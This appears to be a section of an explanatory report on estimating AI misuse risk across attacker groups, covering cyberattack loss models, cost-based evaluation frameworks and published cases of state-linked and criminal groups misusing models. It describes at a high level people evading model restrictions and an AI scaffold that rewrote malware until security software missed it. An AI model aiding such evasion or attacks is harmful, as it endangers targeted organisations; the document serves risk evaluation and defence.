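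Which group poses the greatest risk can also depend on whether risk is measured as marginal or absolute. Without the model, the novices in the original example cause 1 unit of harm, the experts 25 and the state teams 180. With it, the figures are 4, 35 and 186. State teams cause more than four-fifths of the total harm, but experts cause most of the increase. A government deciding whom to monitor should care about the total. For a developer deciding whether to release this model, the increase is usually more relevant, because most of the harm would occur without the model.

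The increase also depends on what each group can already use. If an older, free model has raised novices' success rate to 0.03%, the new one adds one success instead of three. An expert may already have specialised software and experienced colleagues, so a developer needs a separate baseline for each group.

### Estimating the numbers for cyberattacks

SaferAI has tried to replace invented numbers with estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers attackers at every level of RAND's scale, from amateurs who send phishing emails (OC1) to leading state agencies that conduct espionage (OC5). For each kind of attack, it estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial damage if it does.

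To estimate an attack's chance of success, evaluators can divide it into steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities. Small improvements at each step can then make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. An attack with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works 35% of the time. If a model raises the chance for each step to 95%, the attack works 60% of the time.

The researchers first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. They then asked experts how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and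 one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation combined the estimates and their uncertainty into a range of annual losses.

With the best models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. Murray and colleagues found that the models did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios. If these findings are right, a developer can't choose one level of attacker and assume that the results will apply to the others.

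The researchers selected scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, which makes the count of seven out of nine less impressive. They also excluded combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible when describing today's attacks, but it leaves out cases where a model lets weak attackers do something new. The researchers acknowledge that such cases are hard to model because the baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero.

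Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools might slow these attackers down or mislead them. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The lower estimates don't establish that giving spies a model makes them less dangerous.

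Human and simulated experts also disagreed about ransomware against small businesses, the one scenario that both assessed. Their probability estimates were close, but the humans predicted much larger increases in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

The study's most useful finding for choosing a population may be that the human experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. This gap widened as the hypothetical model became more capable. Dangerous-capability tests mostly provide evidence about the chance of success, so better tests alone will not settle which group matters most.

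The scenarios also assume that every attacker, including amateurs, has full access to the model's dangerous capabilities. This is close to the best-elicited assumption, and the same objection applies. The researchers suggest adding another factor, the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which should differ between groups. If all of the experts in the original example got access but only half of the novices did, the novices' added harm would halve and the experts' would not change.

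Comparable work on biology is scarcer. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti of how much AI would raise the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker if it enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A large uplift trial could, in principle, measure the increase in capability that this kind of calculation starts from. There have been too few past attacks to provide much more than a limit on the baseline.

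### Whether attackers would use the capability

An attacker who could use a model may have no reason to. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, argue that attackers adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it allows new kinds of attack and whether it brings in new attackers.

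Researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 realistic requests for help with small technical tasks that an attacker might face. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between a third and just over half correctly. Despite these scores, the researchers rated the risk as only moderate, because this help mostly sped up familiar techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge.

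Phishing is their main example of a capability that did not seem to translate into harm. Language models write fluent emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count fell sharply when a provider of free web domains shut down. Difficulty writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. The researchers also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

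That is hard to reconcile with SaferAI's model, in which amateur phishing had the largest increase. The simulated experts justified their estimates partly by AI's ability to write personalised emails, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought had made little difference. Both could be right, since the later estimates concern better models that can also research individual victims. The real-world figures can't settle the question, because they count reported attacks rather than successful ones and cover only the first years of adoption. Comparing the predicted losses with actual phishing losses over the next few years would be a better test.

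Google DeepMind measures what an attack costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a steep fall in the time, money or expertise needed for stages of an attack that used to demand a lot of it. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of earning $100,000. Its average return is $1,000, so it is worth doing if it costs $500 but not if it costs $2,000. A model that only lowered the cost could therefore greatly increase the number of attackers without improving anyone's chance of success, and a trial that measured only success rates would miss this.

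Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven common types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take up a large share of an attacker's resources, and selected 50 unpublished challenges to test the skills involved. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the challenges, including 40% of those on avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that current models mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

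That conclusion applies to a model from early 2025 that could issue only 30 commands per challenge, which is far too little elicitation to represent a determined attacker today. The framework is still useful because it directs testing to the stages that limit real attackers. However, the main results are success rates and a heat map of possible savings. They don't give the changes in money or hours that evaluators would need to estimate how many more people would have the resources for an attack.

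### Who has been caught misusing models

The published cases of misuse mostly involve organised groups and people with relevant training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from cyberattacks and fraud to biology. According to the Tribune, those responsible included suspected state-backed groups, criminals seeking money, propaganda networks, spyware vendors and politically motivated actors.

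The five biology cases involved working scientists, some possibly supported by states, rather than the lone novice who appears in many safety frameworks. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether the scientists' research was legitimate. The cases are still a good reason to include experts in biological evaluations, because at least some people with relevant training use commercial models for work that could contribute to weapons, and some of them evade restrictions to do it.

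Some attackers in the cyber cases put serious effort into elicitation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) describes a group resembling the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic linked the group to an AI system that detected when security software had caught its malware and rewrote the code until it went undetected. This scaffold combines repeated attempts with automatic feedback, which gave large gains in the tests described earlier.

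An earlier case involved a similar degree of automation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. For a state that already employs skilled hackers, the main benefit may have been the ability to attack many targets with few staff. The example at the start of this section would not capture this benefit, because it gives each state team one attempt and measures only its chance of success.

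These cases can't show how common each type of attacker is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel operations, which it says "aren't typical misuse". A novice who asks a few alarming questions and gives up is unlikely to appear in such a report, even if thousands do the same.

Uneven detection adds another bias. In another invented example, 1,000 novices and 20 state-linked teams misuse a model, and the company catches 1% of the novices and half of the teams. It finds ten of each, although novices make up 98% of those misusing the model. The bias could be reversed if skilled groups hide better. Companies also know most about groups that security analysts already follow. For example, part of the Google data behind the cost framework came from known state-linked groups' use of Gemini.

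Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to count, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to prefer these models if they remain about as capable as closed ones, since their safeguards are easier to bypass. The most careful attackers may therefore be missing from company reports.

None of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, apart from one in which someone was copying a model's abilities by training another on its output. This is hard to interpret. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came out only in June 2026, so attackers had less time to misuse them and Anthropic had less time to notice.

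Developers could make this evidence more useful by publishing the number of confirmed cases for each type of actor, including unremarkable and unsuccessful ones, and explaining how they found them. Evaluators would then have a minimum count for each type and some idea of which types a developer is most likely to miss, though they still wouldn't know how many attackers went undetected.
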